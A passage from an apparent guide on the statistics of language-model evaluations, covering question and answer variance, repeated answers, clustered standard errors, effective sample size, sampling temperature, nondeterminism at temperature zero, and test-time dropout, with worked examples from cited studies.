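Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. Suppose the evaluator draws n questions, collects K answers to each, and scores each question by its share of correct answers. The law of total variance splits the variance of this score into question variance and answer variance. Question variance stays the same however many answers the evaluator collects, while averaging K independent answers divides the answer variance by K. For the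 mean over n independent questions,

variance = (question variance + answer variance / K) / n

In Miller's example, the success rates on different questions are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The question variance is then 1/12, and the answer variance, which is the average of r(1 − r) over all success rates r, is 1/6. With one answer per question, they add up to 1/4. A second answer halves the answer variance, which cuts the total by a third, to 1/6. Four answers cut the total by half, and six cut it by five ninths. More answers can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the question variance of 1/12 remains.

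Some tests allow the full reduction without any repeats. If a language model answers a multiple-choice question without reasoning first, the evaluator can record the probability it gives to the right option instead of sampling an answer, and Miller recommends this wherever it is possible. (Setting the sampling temperature to zero is not a substitute, since it can change the success rates themselves.)

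Repeating questions may help much less on real tests than Miller's example suggests. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode and ran each problem five times per prompt. Unlimited repeats would have divided the variance by 1.34 for the median model and 1.71 for the most inconsistent one, compared with 3 in Miller's example. Confidence intervals would have narrowed by only 14% and 23%. On average, a model either solved or failed a problem all five times in 80% of cases. Zhou and colleagues used a fairly low sampling temperature, 0.3, so these limits may not hold at higher temperatures. Repeats would also help more on a test with more problems of medium difficulty.

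### Why fresh questions beat repeats

Suppose the budget covers a fixed total of N answers, so that n = N/K. The formula becomes

variance = (K × question variance + answer variance) / N

For a fixed total number of answers, the uncertainty in the score rises with K, the number of answers per question, whenever questions differ in difficulty, so one answer per question is best. The table shows the effect for 100 answers in Miller's example.

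| Questions × answers to each | Standard deviation of the score, in points | Fresh questions that would be as precise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 5.0 | 100 |
| 50 × 2 | 5.8 | 75 |
| 20 × 5 | 7.6 | 43 |
| 10 × 10 | 10.0 | 25 |
| 1 × 100 | 29.2 | 3 |

Repeats can still pay if new questions are expensive. Let a question cost c_q to prepare and each answer cost c_a to generate and grade. Minimising the variance for a fixed total cost gives

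best K = √((answer variance × c_q) / (question variance × c_a))

On the LeetCode problems, the answer variance was about 0.28 times the question variance, so five answers per problem are best if a new problem costs about 88 times as much as an answer. Zhou and colleagues write that repeats become worthwhile at a cost ratio of about 3.5, where the formula gives K = 1. But K, the number of answers per problem, has to be a whole number, so a second answer reduces the variance for a given budget only if the ratio is above 2/0.28, or about 7.

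For short answers from a language model, an expert-written question can easily be that expensive. But Bhardwaj's cost estimates imply $5 to $15 per run for expensive agents. If the agents' variance splits in the same way, five runs per task are best only when a new task costs roughly $440 to $1,300.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compared several ways of spending a fixed number of model calls on MMLU. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. Making each call three times was 1.6 to 2.4 times more error-prone than an allocation based on a small pilot, which used all the available questions first and then varied the wording of the prompt. However, varying the prompt means the result describes an average over several prompts, not a single configuration.

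A few repeats are worth having for another reason, which is that the evaluator can't separate the two variances with only one answer per question. With K answers, and r̂ as the observed share correct on a question, the estimates are

answer variance = average of r̂(1 − r̂) × K/(K − 1)

question variance = variance of r̂ across questions − answer variance / K

The subtraction is necessary because inconsistent answers cause some of the observed spread between questions. Zhou and colleagues tried this with two or three runs on half of their problems. They used this pilot to predict the largest factor by which repeats could reduce the variance on the other half, with an average error of 0.18 to 0.27.

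Repeats are also more useful when an evaluator compares two systems on the same questions. Similar systems tend to get the same questions wrong, so subtracting one score from the other cancels much of the question variance but not the answer variance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that answer variance was usually the larger part of what remained. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, averaging many answers to each problem reduced the standard error of the difference between two typical models from about 4 points to 1 or 2.

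### A population of tasks or a fixed list

So far the claim has been about the whole population from which the questions came. An evaluator may instead want to know only how well the system does on the questions in the test. Differences in difficulty then add no uncertainty, because a second run of the test would use the same questions. The variance is

variance = answer variance / (nK)

and every answer counts equally, whichever question it belongs to. In Miller's example, 100 answers give a standard deviation of about 4.1 points on average for every row of the table.

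These two claims correspond to what NIST calls generalized accuracy and benchmark accuracy. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) gives examples where the fixed list is the right target, such as reporting a score on a published benchmark or auditing a bank of exam questions. Wang adds important unsolved problems and driving tests with published questions, but argues that most evaluations are meant to measure an underlying ability.

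Hoeffding's inequality gives a different number of trials for each claim. For the claim about the population, the independent results are the n question scores, so the bound is still exp(−2nt²). K does not appear because the inequality must hold even for a system that always answers a given question the same way. The running example therefore needs 150 questions, whether the evaluator collects one answer to each or a hundred.

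For a fixed list of questions, the independent results are the nK answers, and p is the average success rate over the list. The bound becomes exp(−2nKt²), so 150 answers are enough, such as five answers to each of 30 questions. The answers to a question must be independent of one another, which they would not be if the model's provider resent a stored reply.

Using the fixed-list number for a population claim can cause large errors. If a system always gives the same answer to a given question, asking it 15 questions ten times each produces 150 answers but only 15 independent results. With the cut-off at 30%, an incapable configuration passes 16% of the time, by getting at least 5 of the 15 questions right, and a capable one fails 22% of the time. With 150 separate questions, both error rates would be below 1%.

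For this reason, Miller warns against pooling all the answers into one ordinary standard error. Zhou and colleagues measured the resulting error for one prompt, with 495 runs per model. The interval from pooled runs was about half the correct width for claims about new problems and about twice the correct width for claims about the 99 test problems. With correct intervals for new problems, the data could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard.

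Some tests lie between the two cases because the evaluator draws a sample of questions from a long but finite list. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives the variance for this design. If the list has L questions and the evaluator draws n of them without replacement, the question variance shrinks by a factor of 1 − n/L:

variance = ((1 − n/L) × question variance + answer variance / K) / n

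Drawing half the questions on the list halves the contribution of question variance, and using all of them removes it. For a fixed number of answers, the evaluator should still ask every question once before repeating any.

Once every available question has been used, repeat attempts need not be spread equally. Jo and Wilson propose trying every question a few times, then dividing the remaining attempts in proportion to the standard deviation of each question's results. If success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the ideal allocation reduces the variance by only about 7% compared with equal allocation. The reduction can be much larger when the system always solves or always fails most questions, as on the LeetCode problems. But if the system solves a question only once in twenty attempts, it will usually fail all of the first few, and the procedure will give that question no more. An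 evaluator looking for rare successes should therefore avoid this method or begin with many attempts at every question.

### When questions come in groups

Different questions may also not be independent. A reading test can have ten questions about one passage, and a mathematics test can contain many versions of one problem. If a system misunderstands the passage, it may get all ten questions wrong.

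The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how strongly results in the same group go together. It is the variance between groups divided by the total variance. With m questions in each group, ignoring the grouping makes the variance of the average too small by a factor called the design effect, which Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, credits to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys:

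design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = number of results / design effect

If ρ is zero, every result counts in full. If ρ is 1, each group counts as one result.

Repeated answers are a special case in which each question is a group and m equals K. The intraclass correlation ρ is then the question variance divided by the sum of the question and answer variances. It is 1/3 in Miller's example and had a median of 0.744 on the LeetCode problems. The bell-curve calculation for rates of 0.2 and 0.4 gave 54 trials, each with a new question. With five answers per question, the evaluator needs 25 questions and 125 answers if ρ is 1/3. If ρ is 0.744, the evaluator needs 43 questions and 215 answers, which is 11 fewer questions but 161 more answers than with a new question for each trial.

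As the number of answers to one question grows, their effective sample size approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models judged each item in a test ten times. Across 21 combinations of model and prompt, the ten judgments were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Even for the most favourable combination, 20 judgments would be equivalent to only 1.89 independent ones.

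*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, shows how much the grouping of questions can matter. Its roughly 5,000 questions are variants of a little over 100 rules, about 45 per rule. The average intraclass correlation across 30 models was 0.896. The design effect is therefore 1 + 44 × 0.896, or about 40, and the effective sample size is only about 130. For a model that scores 75%, accounting for the grouping widens the 95% confidence interval from ±1.2 points to ±7.5. Writing more variants of the same rules would hardly narrow it.

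Groups often differ in size, and the evaluator may not know ρ. Clustered standard errors deal with both problems by estimating the dependence directly from the scores. For every pair of questions in the same group, the evaluator multiplies the amounts by which the two scores differ from the overall average. Adding up these products gives

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

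where SE is the standard error, n is the total number of questions, s̄ is the average score, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If questions in a group tend to succeed or fail together, most products are positive and the standard error grows.

Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM presents each math problem in ten languages. Dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio of the two standard errors gives the effective sample size.

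| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered SE / ordinary SE | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

On MGSM, ten translations of a problem therefore provide slightly less information than three separate problems. RACE-H has fewer than half as many questions as DROP but provides more independent information about these models.

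Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) recommends grouping results by the unit that evaluators sampled at random. If a test repeats every question and also has several questions per passage, the passage is the group. If the questions are unrelated, it is enough to average the scores for each question and calculate the standard error across those averages. Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework, does this when the evaluator asks for several answers per question.

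Clustered standard errors become unreliable when there are only a few groups. Qiu tested this on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of school mathematics problems from templates. The standard deviation of a score on 100 problems was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true score 99% of the time with 100 templates but only 51% of the time with ten. Resampling whole templates, a method closely related to clustered standard errors, raised the ten-template figure to 85%, still short of 95%.

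With still fewer groups, a test contains almost no information about how much groups differ. Qiu also studied SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks from 12 code repositories. Resampling whole repositories produced intervals that contained the true score only 53% of the time when 40 tasks came from two repositories, and never when all 40 came from one.

Qiu's remedy is to estimate ρ from earlier results. On SWE-bench Verified, the results of ten earlier systems predicted to within 3% how much a typical new system's standard deviation would grow when the tasks came from a few repositories, as long as there were at least two. Tasks from the same repository were only weakly related (ρ was about 0.04), but 20 tasks from each of two repositories still gave only as much precision as about 26 tasks drawn at random.

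### 328 prompts or 1,640 answers

A safety test in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which Kaur analyses, shows how easily people can miscount repeated answers. Anthropic gave the model 328 prompts and collected five answers to each, for a total of 1,640. It reported four cases in which an answer scored as more harmful than a standard refusal.

Those four cases are prompts, so the share is 4 out of 328, or 1.2%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Dividing by the 1,640 answers instead would be a mistake, because a number of prompts divided by a number of answers measures neither the share of harmful prompts nor the share of harmful answers. It would give 0.24%, with an interval from 0.07% to 0.62%, and make the model look five times safer.

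Kaur argues that the share of harmful answers is what matters for deployment, because users receive answers. The model card does not give enough information to calculate that share. If Anthropic counted a prompt whenever at least one of its five answers was harmful, there were between 4 and 20 harmful answers, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total.

Even with an exact count, the 1,640 answers would not be independent trials. According to the model card, one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its answers, while most prompts produced no harmful answers. If ρ were 0.5, for example, the design effect would be 3 and the answers would be equivalent to about 547 independent ones. Kaur cautions against putting this kind of adjusted number into the exact binomial formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. A beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate vary from prompt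 to prompt, gives a more reliable interval.

Another weakness of the share of harmful prompts is that it depends on how many answers the evaluator collects per prompt. If a prompt draws a harmful answer 10% of the time, five attempts will produce at least one harmful answer 41% of the time. Two developers can therefore compare their shares only if they collected the same number of answers per prompt.

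Kaur recommends that developers state whether they count prompts or answers and publish either ρ or the effective sample size. In a preliminary review of nine public safety disclosures, Kaur found only one result that gave both an exact number of harmful cases and an exact total. None of the nine reported how strongly the results depended on one another.

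## What the sampling temperature changes

A language model can answer the same question differently each time because its software picks each token partly at random. The sampling temperature controls how random the choice is, and evaluators often set it to zero, hoping for steadier scores. If each trial uses a new question, setting the temperature to zero changes the number of trials they need only by raising or lowering the success rate.

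### From scores to probabilities

At each step, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could write next. If zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of picking token i is

exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Sampling at a temperature of 1 uses the model's own token probabilities. Any other positive temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10% become 60%, 38% and 2% at a temperature of 0.5, and 43%, 38% and 19% at a temperature of 2.

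At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software instead always picks the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. In the example, that is the 50% token.

At a temperature of zero, a slight preference for one method can decide every run. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model starts with method A 55% of the time and method B 45% of the time, and only method B works. Its success rate is 45% at a temperature of 1 and zero at a temperature of zero. If only method A works, lowering the temperature from 1 to zero raises the success rate from 55% to 100%.

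### Why a lower temperature doesn't save trials

In a section headed "Don't touch the thermostat!", Miller argues against lowering the temperature just to reduce the randomness of the scores. His first example is a true/false test that the model answers with a single token. At a temperature of 1, the model's chance of answering correctly varies from question to question, spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 0, the model always gives its more probable answer, so it always gets a question right if that chance was above one half and wrong otherwise.

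Setting the temperature to zero removes the answer variance of 1/6. But it also makes the success rate on each question either 0 or 1, which triples the question variance from 1/12 to 1/4. In a second example, where the success rates are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the average changes too.

| | Success rate | Question variance | Answer variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example, temperature 1 | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
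| First example, temperature 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Second example, temperature 1 | 2/3 | 1/27 | 5/27 | 2/9 |
| Second example, temperature 0 | 3/4 | 3/16 | 0 | 3/16 |

In the first example, the total variance is 1/4 at both temperatures, so an evaluator who asks each question once needs the same number of trials at either.

If the evaluator asks each question several times, temperature zero is worse than a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 1, five answers per question reduce the variance of a question's score from 0.25 to 0.117, so the same precision takes fewer than half as many questions. At zero, the model gives the same answer all five times, so the variance stays at 0.25. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) mentions that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran AIME25, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, ten times per model. At temperature zero, those 300 answers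 would contain no more information than 30.

The total variance falls in the second example only because the success rate has moved from 67% to 75%. An estimate of the success rate at a temperature of 1 would be off by 8 percentage points, however many trials were run at zero. Wang likewise distinguishes averaging several answers, which reduces noise without changing the expected score, from lowering the temperature, which reduces noise but also changes the expected score.

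The shift can be much larger when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose again that a system answers with a single token, and that it has a 40% chance of getting each question right. If its wrong answers are spread over several options with less than 40% each, the right answer is the most likely one, so the system scores 100% at temperature zero. If a single wrong option has the other 60%, the system scores zero.

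Temperature zero has an advantage when the claim concerns only a fixed list of questions. Question variance doesn't matter for such a claim, so if the system really is deterministic, asking every question once gives the exact success rate. That rate applies only to the temperature-zero configuration.

### The success rate can rise or fall

In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured how the success rate on individual questions depends on temperature. They tested four fairly small open models on problems in programming, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs. They typically collected 1,500 answers to each question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures.

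On almost every question, the model's success rate followed one of two patterns as the temperature rose. If the model answered correctly at temperature zero, its success rate started at 100% and fell. If it answered incorrectly at zero, the rate started at 0%, rose to a single peak and then fell. (These starting values follow from the definition of greedy decoding rather than from measurements, since the lowest temperature tested was 0.075.) The success rate on a whole test is the average of these curves, so raising the temperature slightly above zero helps if the model gains more on the questions it fails at zero than it loses on the rest.

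Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, studied the effect of temperature on agents that fix software. They used the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, three models and two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and carry out its commands. One scaffold was their own minimal nano-agent, and the other was R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE-preview's developers used to train that model. They ran each combination of model and scaffold on the whole benchmark ten times at the temperature the model's developers recommend and ten times at zero, for a total of 60,000 runs on single tasks.

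| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Solved at that temperature | Solved at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
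| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

The numbers in parentheses are standard deviations across the ten runs, in percentage points. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for this kind of work, did far worse at temperature zero with both scaffolds. Devstral-2 barely changed, but its recommended temperature was already close to zero, so the experiment doesn't show how it would do at a temperature of 1.

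The drop in DeepSWE-preview's success rate makes the capability much harder to detect. Suppose an incapable system would solve 10% of the tasks, and the evaluator allows error rates of 5%. With the nano-agent scaffold, DeepSWE-preview's success rate is 21.4 points higher than the incapable system's at a temperature of 1 and 10.4 points higher at zero. Hoeffding's inequality requires 131 trials at a temperature of 1 and 554 at zero, about four times as many. The bell-curve calculation gives 35 and 124 trials.

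An evaluator who planned the test for a temperature of 1 but ran it at zero would also set the cut-off too high. The cut-off would be 20.7%, the midpoint between 10% and 31.4%, which is just above the 20.4% that DeepSWE-preview solves at zero. The model would fail the test more often than not, and running more trials would not help.

Raising the temperature can also lower a model's success rate. In *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026), models had to write out nested expressions as text and then reconstruct them. The success rate of Microsoft's Phi-4 fell from 35.7% at temperature 0 to 30.7% at 0.4 and 13.9% at 1. It fell most on the deepest expressions, from 34.6% to 12.7%, but stayed between 53% and 63% on expressions with only two levels. This may be because errors can build up over a long answer. With the same assumed success rate of 10% for an incapable system, Hoeffding's inequality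 requires 91 trials at temperature 0 and 3,940 at temperature 1.

Other studies found that temperature had little effect over the usual range. *3DCodeBench* (2026) asked three of Google's Gemini 3 models to write programs that build 3D objects. For the two stronger models, Pro and Flash, results at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1 were indistinguishable, while the weakest, Flash Lite, did best at 0.7. All three did worst at 2. Temperature 0 also made the two smaller models write much more reasoning before they answered.

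In *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), Shefa, Salado and colleagues had models look for flaws in engineering requirements. The models' errors changed only modestly across five temperatures, and in no consistent direction. An evaluator can't safely assume a new model will be this insensitive to temperature, because DeepSWE-preview and the model it was built from responded to it very differently on the same tasks.

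### Why temperature zero still gives different answers

In all six combinations that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the standard deviation between runs was at least as large at temperature zero as at the recommended temperature. The ten runs at temperature zero should have been identical, because greedy decoding involves no random choices. Over the whole experiment, the best and worst of ten runs with the same settings differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

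These spreads reflect only variation in answers, because every run used the same 500 tasks. For DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym at a temperature of 1, the standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. If each run had used 500 new tasks drawn at random, the standard deviation would have been about 2.1 points.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains where much of the variation comes from. The AI company's researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

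The cause is rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010.

A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and it may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. The last digits of the logits therefore depend on how busy the server is. This rarely matters, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that it can change which token ranks first when the top two are almost tied. Each later token depends on the text so far, so two answers to the same prompt can then become increasingly different.

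Thinking Machines fixed the problem by rewriting the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depends on batch size. All 1,000 completions were then identical. The fix made the model slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one.

Changing the batch size doesn't always change the answer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B as a single request, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies, and in a mixed batch of 128 requests. Only the batch of 8 gave a different answer, starting at token 58.

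Hardware can also change the results, even at temperature zero. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested models at that temperature in 12 settings with different chip types, chip counts and batch sizes. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics problems had a standard deviation of up to 9 points between settings. With a 32-bit format, the variation almost disappeared. Reasoning models varied more than others, and their two most likely tokens often had nearly equal probabilities.

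The effect of temperature zero depends on the task. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, argues that it still greatly reduces variance, because the answer can change only where two tokens are almost equally likely. That is plausible for a short translation, but an agent chooses thousands of tokens in a row, and a single near-tie can make two runs diverge. With DeepSWE-preview and nano-agent, two runs typically first differed at token 5 at a temperature of 1 and at token 56 at temperature zero, which is still very early in a run.

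In an example from Bjarnason and colleagues, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to Django, a web programming framework. Two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens, and then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first looked in a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory and succeeded.

Retrying a failed task can help even at temperature zero, because the model's output can still vary between attempts. Devstral-2's success rate with R2E-Gym at temperature zero rose from 35.4% to about 60% when Bjarnason and colleagues counted a task as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeded. This was the largest gain from retries in the experiment.

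Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (*ReasonBENCH*, 2025) also found that scores varied about as much at temperature zero as at 0.7, and in some cases more. They conclude that random sampling is not the main source of the variation. Their result shows that removing random sampling is not enough to make scores stable, but sampling may still have an effect at 0.7. Once two runs have diverged, further random choices may add little to the difference between them.

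Repeated answers may differ even at temperature zero. Requests sent at the same time may share a batch, so their answers may agree more than answers to requests sent on different days. Spreading the repeats over time is therefore safer.

### The best temperature for several attempts

Some claims allow the system several attempts. A programmer can run tests on ten versions of a program and keep one that works, and an attacker can keep trying until an attack succeeds. If the claim concerns success within 16 attempts, the evaluator should count all 16 attempts at a problem as one trial.

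Orly and colleagues found that the best temperature often rises with the number of attempts. The table shows their results for Mistral 7B, an older open model, on a set of programming problems. They left out problems that the model almost never solved at any temperature, so the success rates are higher than on the full benchmark.

| Attempts per problem | Solved at temperature 0.3 | Solved at 0.8 | Solved at 1.0 |
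|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.6% | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| 16 | 38.0% | 47.5% | 46.6% |
| 256 | 60.8% | 81.4% | 82.1% |
| 512 | 66.0% | 87.9% | 89.1% |

Of these temperatures, 0.3 is the best with one attempt but clearly the worst with 16 or more. At a low temperature the model tends to repeat the same mistake, so extra attempts add little. If an incapable system would solve 10% of the problems within 16 attempts, then by Hoeffding's inequality, telling a capable system from it takes 77 problems at a temperature of 0.3 but only 43 at 0.8.

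Orly and colleagues prove that the problems that matter most for K attempts are those the system solves about once in K tries. In those K attempts, it will almost certainly solve much easier problems and fail much harder ones at any reasonable temperature. Harder problems therefore matter more as the number of attempts grows, and they often have a higher best temperature. But for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, the best temperature on the programming problems stayed at 0.8 or 0.9 from a single attempt to 1,024.

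They also worked out the best way to divide the attempts among different temperatures. For some numbers of attempts, the best mixture solved about 10% more problems than any given fixed temperature. But it was hardly better than a single temperature chosen to suit the number of attempts, so an evaluator can usually use just one temperature.

Extra attempts also help an incapable system if it can guess. The questions about other people's beliefs had 15 options, so a blind guess is right 6.7% of the time, but at least one of 16 independent guesses is right 67% of the time. The best temperatures on these questions were unusually high, up to 3 for Qwen3-8B, perhaps partly because a higher temperature spreads a model's guesses over more options. An evaluator who allows several attempts must assume a higher success rate for an incapable system.

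### Which temperature to test

A claim about a product should be tested at the temperature people will use, which is usually the provider's default. The success rates assumed for incapable and capable systems must also be for that temperature. Temperature zero is right if the product will run at zero, but wanting less noisy scores is not a good reason to use it.

When testing for a dangerous capability, the evaluator should look for the temperature at which the system does best, because an attacker who controls the settings can do the same. The evaluator should run this search on a separate set of questions and fix the temperature before the real test, because reporting the best of several full tests would raise the false alarm rate. If the attacker can make many attempts, the search should account for that.

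If people will use a system at many temperatures, testing it at one temperature isn't enough. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* recommends reporting how much the result changes with the setting.

Evaluators cannot set the temperature for some models. GPT-5 mini rejects a temperature of 0.2 and allows only the default of 1, according to an error message quoted in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies, ignores the temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7. Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, a guide for web programmers, warns that a silently ignored setting is more dangerous than an error because the program still appears to work.

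Nette lists Gemini among the models that ignore the temperature setting, but the Gemini 3 models in *3DCodeBench* clearly got worse when it was set to 2. Evaluators should therefore check whether the setting works on the exact model they are testing, for example by comparing a few dozen answers at the lowest and highest temperatures it accepts.

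## What dropout and other noise inside the network change

Sampling temperature acts at the last step, when the software picks a token using the network's scores. Noise inside the network changes those scores, so answers can vary even at temperature zero. The best-known kind is dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. Evaluators rarely encounter dropout by accident, but some add it on purpose, and it can lower a success rate enough to hide a capability.

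### Dropout in training and in use

A neural network passes numbers, called activations, from one layer of units to the next. In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) described a training method that repeatedly sets the activations of randomly chosen units to zero. The pattern of units that are off is called the mask. Because any unit may be off, the network can't learn to rely on one exact combination of a few units. This reduces overfitting, which is when a network learns its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones.

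Dropout in effect trains a huge number of thinned networks that share their weights. Ideally, a user would average the predictions of all these networks. Srivastava and colleagues approximate this average by switching every unit on and shrinking the weights. If a unit was present half the time in training, halving its outgoing weights gives the next layer the same input it received from that unit on average during training. The full network needs only one pass and adds no randomness of its own, so dropout is normally off outside training.

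Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout on at test time. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, showed that training with dropout can be interpreted as approximate Bayesian inference, which considers many plausible networks instead of one. The user runs the same input through the network many times, switching off a different random set of activations each time, and treats the spread of the predictions as a measure of uncertainty. The benchmark in *probly* (2026) uses 100 passes per input. It also includes DropConnect, which switches off individual weights instead of activations.

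According to *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2020), predictions from different masks tend to agree too much, so their spread understates the uncertainty. Gardoș (2026), in *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks*, adds that some of the spread may simply reflect the injected noise. The spread describes the network's predictions and can't replace an error bar on a success rate.

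Many large language models, including Meta's Llama family, have no dropout layers (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Hallucination Detection Through Noise Injection*). Developers usually train such models on each text only once, which leaves little room for overfitting. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters this way with varying amounts of dropout, and the models without dropout did best. If a model has no dropout layers, dropout noise arises only when an evaluator adds it, and the result then describes a different configuration, the model plus the noise.

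### How far dropout lowers accuracy

Caiado and Hahsler (2026), in *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, measured the effect on 19 language models, all small by current standards (about 4 million to 355 million parameters). They trained each model to answer true or false on 800 items and tested it on another 200. Half of the items concerned facts from Wikipedia, and half concerned whether a sentence was the right continuation of an everyday scene. True and false items were equally common, so guessing scores about 50%.

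They tried five dropout settings and ran the test 100 times at each, with new masks every time. At the mildest setting, which switches off 10% of units at random, ten of the 19 models were less accurate than without dropout. The table shows the five largest losses and the number of trials that Hoeffding's inequality requires for 5% error rates. The calculation assumes that dropout doesn't change the incapable rate.

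| Model | Accuracy without dropout | Accuracy with dropout | Trials if the incapable rate is 0.40 | Trials if the incapable rate is 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| roberta-base-squad2 | 0.735 | 0.497 | 54 → 637 | 109 → no number is enough |
| albert-base-v2 | 0.640 | 0.489 | 105 → 757 | 306 → no number is enough |
| deberta-v3-base | 0.800 | 0.700 | 38 → 67 | 67 → 150 |
| electra-base-discriminator | 0.735 | 0.673 | 54 → 81 | 109 → 201 |
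| spanbert-base-cased | 0.745 | 0.701 | 51 → 67 | 100 → 149 |

For roberta-base-squad2 and an incapable rate of 0.40, dropout cuts the gap from 0.335 to 0.097. The number of trials needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so dropout raises that number about twelvefold.

An incapable rate of 0.40 is low for this test, because a system that guesses every time scores 0.50. A system could score 0.40 if a fifth of its answers were unreadable and it guessed the rest. With dropout on, roberta-base-squad2 does no better than guessing, so more trials can't separate it from a system that guesses every time.

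Of the ten models whose losses Caiado and Hahsler call severe, only three lost 10 points or more, and six lost 4.4 points or less. The test had 200 items, so some of the small losses might not recur with new items. The five losses in the table would by themselves lower the average over all 19 models by 3.1 points, but the average fell by only 1.4 points, so some of the other models must have done better with dropout on.

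Stronger dropout did much more damage. With 60% of units off, average accuracy on factual items fell to 53.3%, from 80.4% without dropout, while accuracy on everyday scenes only fell from 50.8% to 49.7%. Caiado and Hahsler conclude that reasoning withstands dropout better than memory does. Their numbers are weak evidence for this, because average accuracy on everyday scenes was already close to chance without dropout and had little room to fall.

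Two odd results are a reason to check that the dropout setting works. The accuracy of albert-base-v2 varied by 1.3 points between passes even with dropout set to zero, so some randomness must have remained. GPT-Neo-125M showed no variation at all with dropout on. Its answers may be very stable, or the setting may have had no effect on that model. An evaluator can check by comparing the network's raw scores for one input across a few passes, since noise should change them even when the final answer stays the same.

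### Adding noise instead of switching units off

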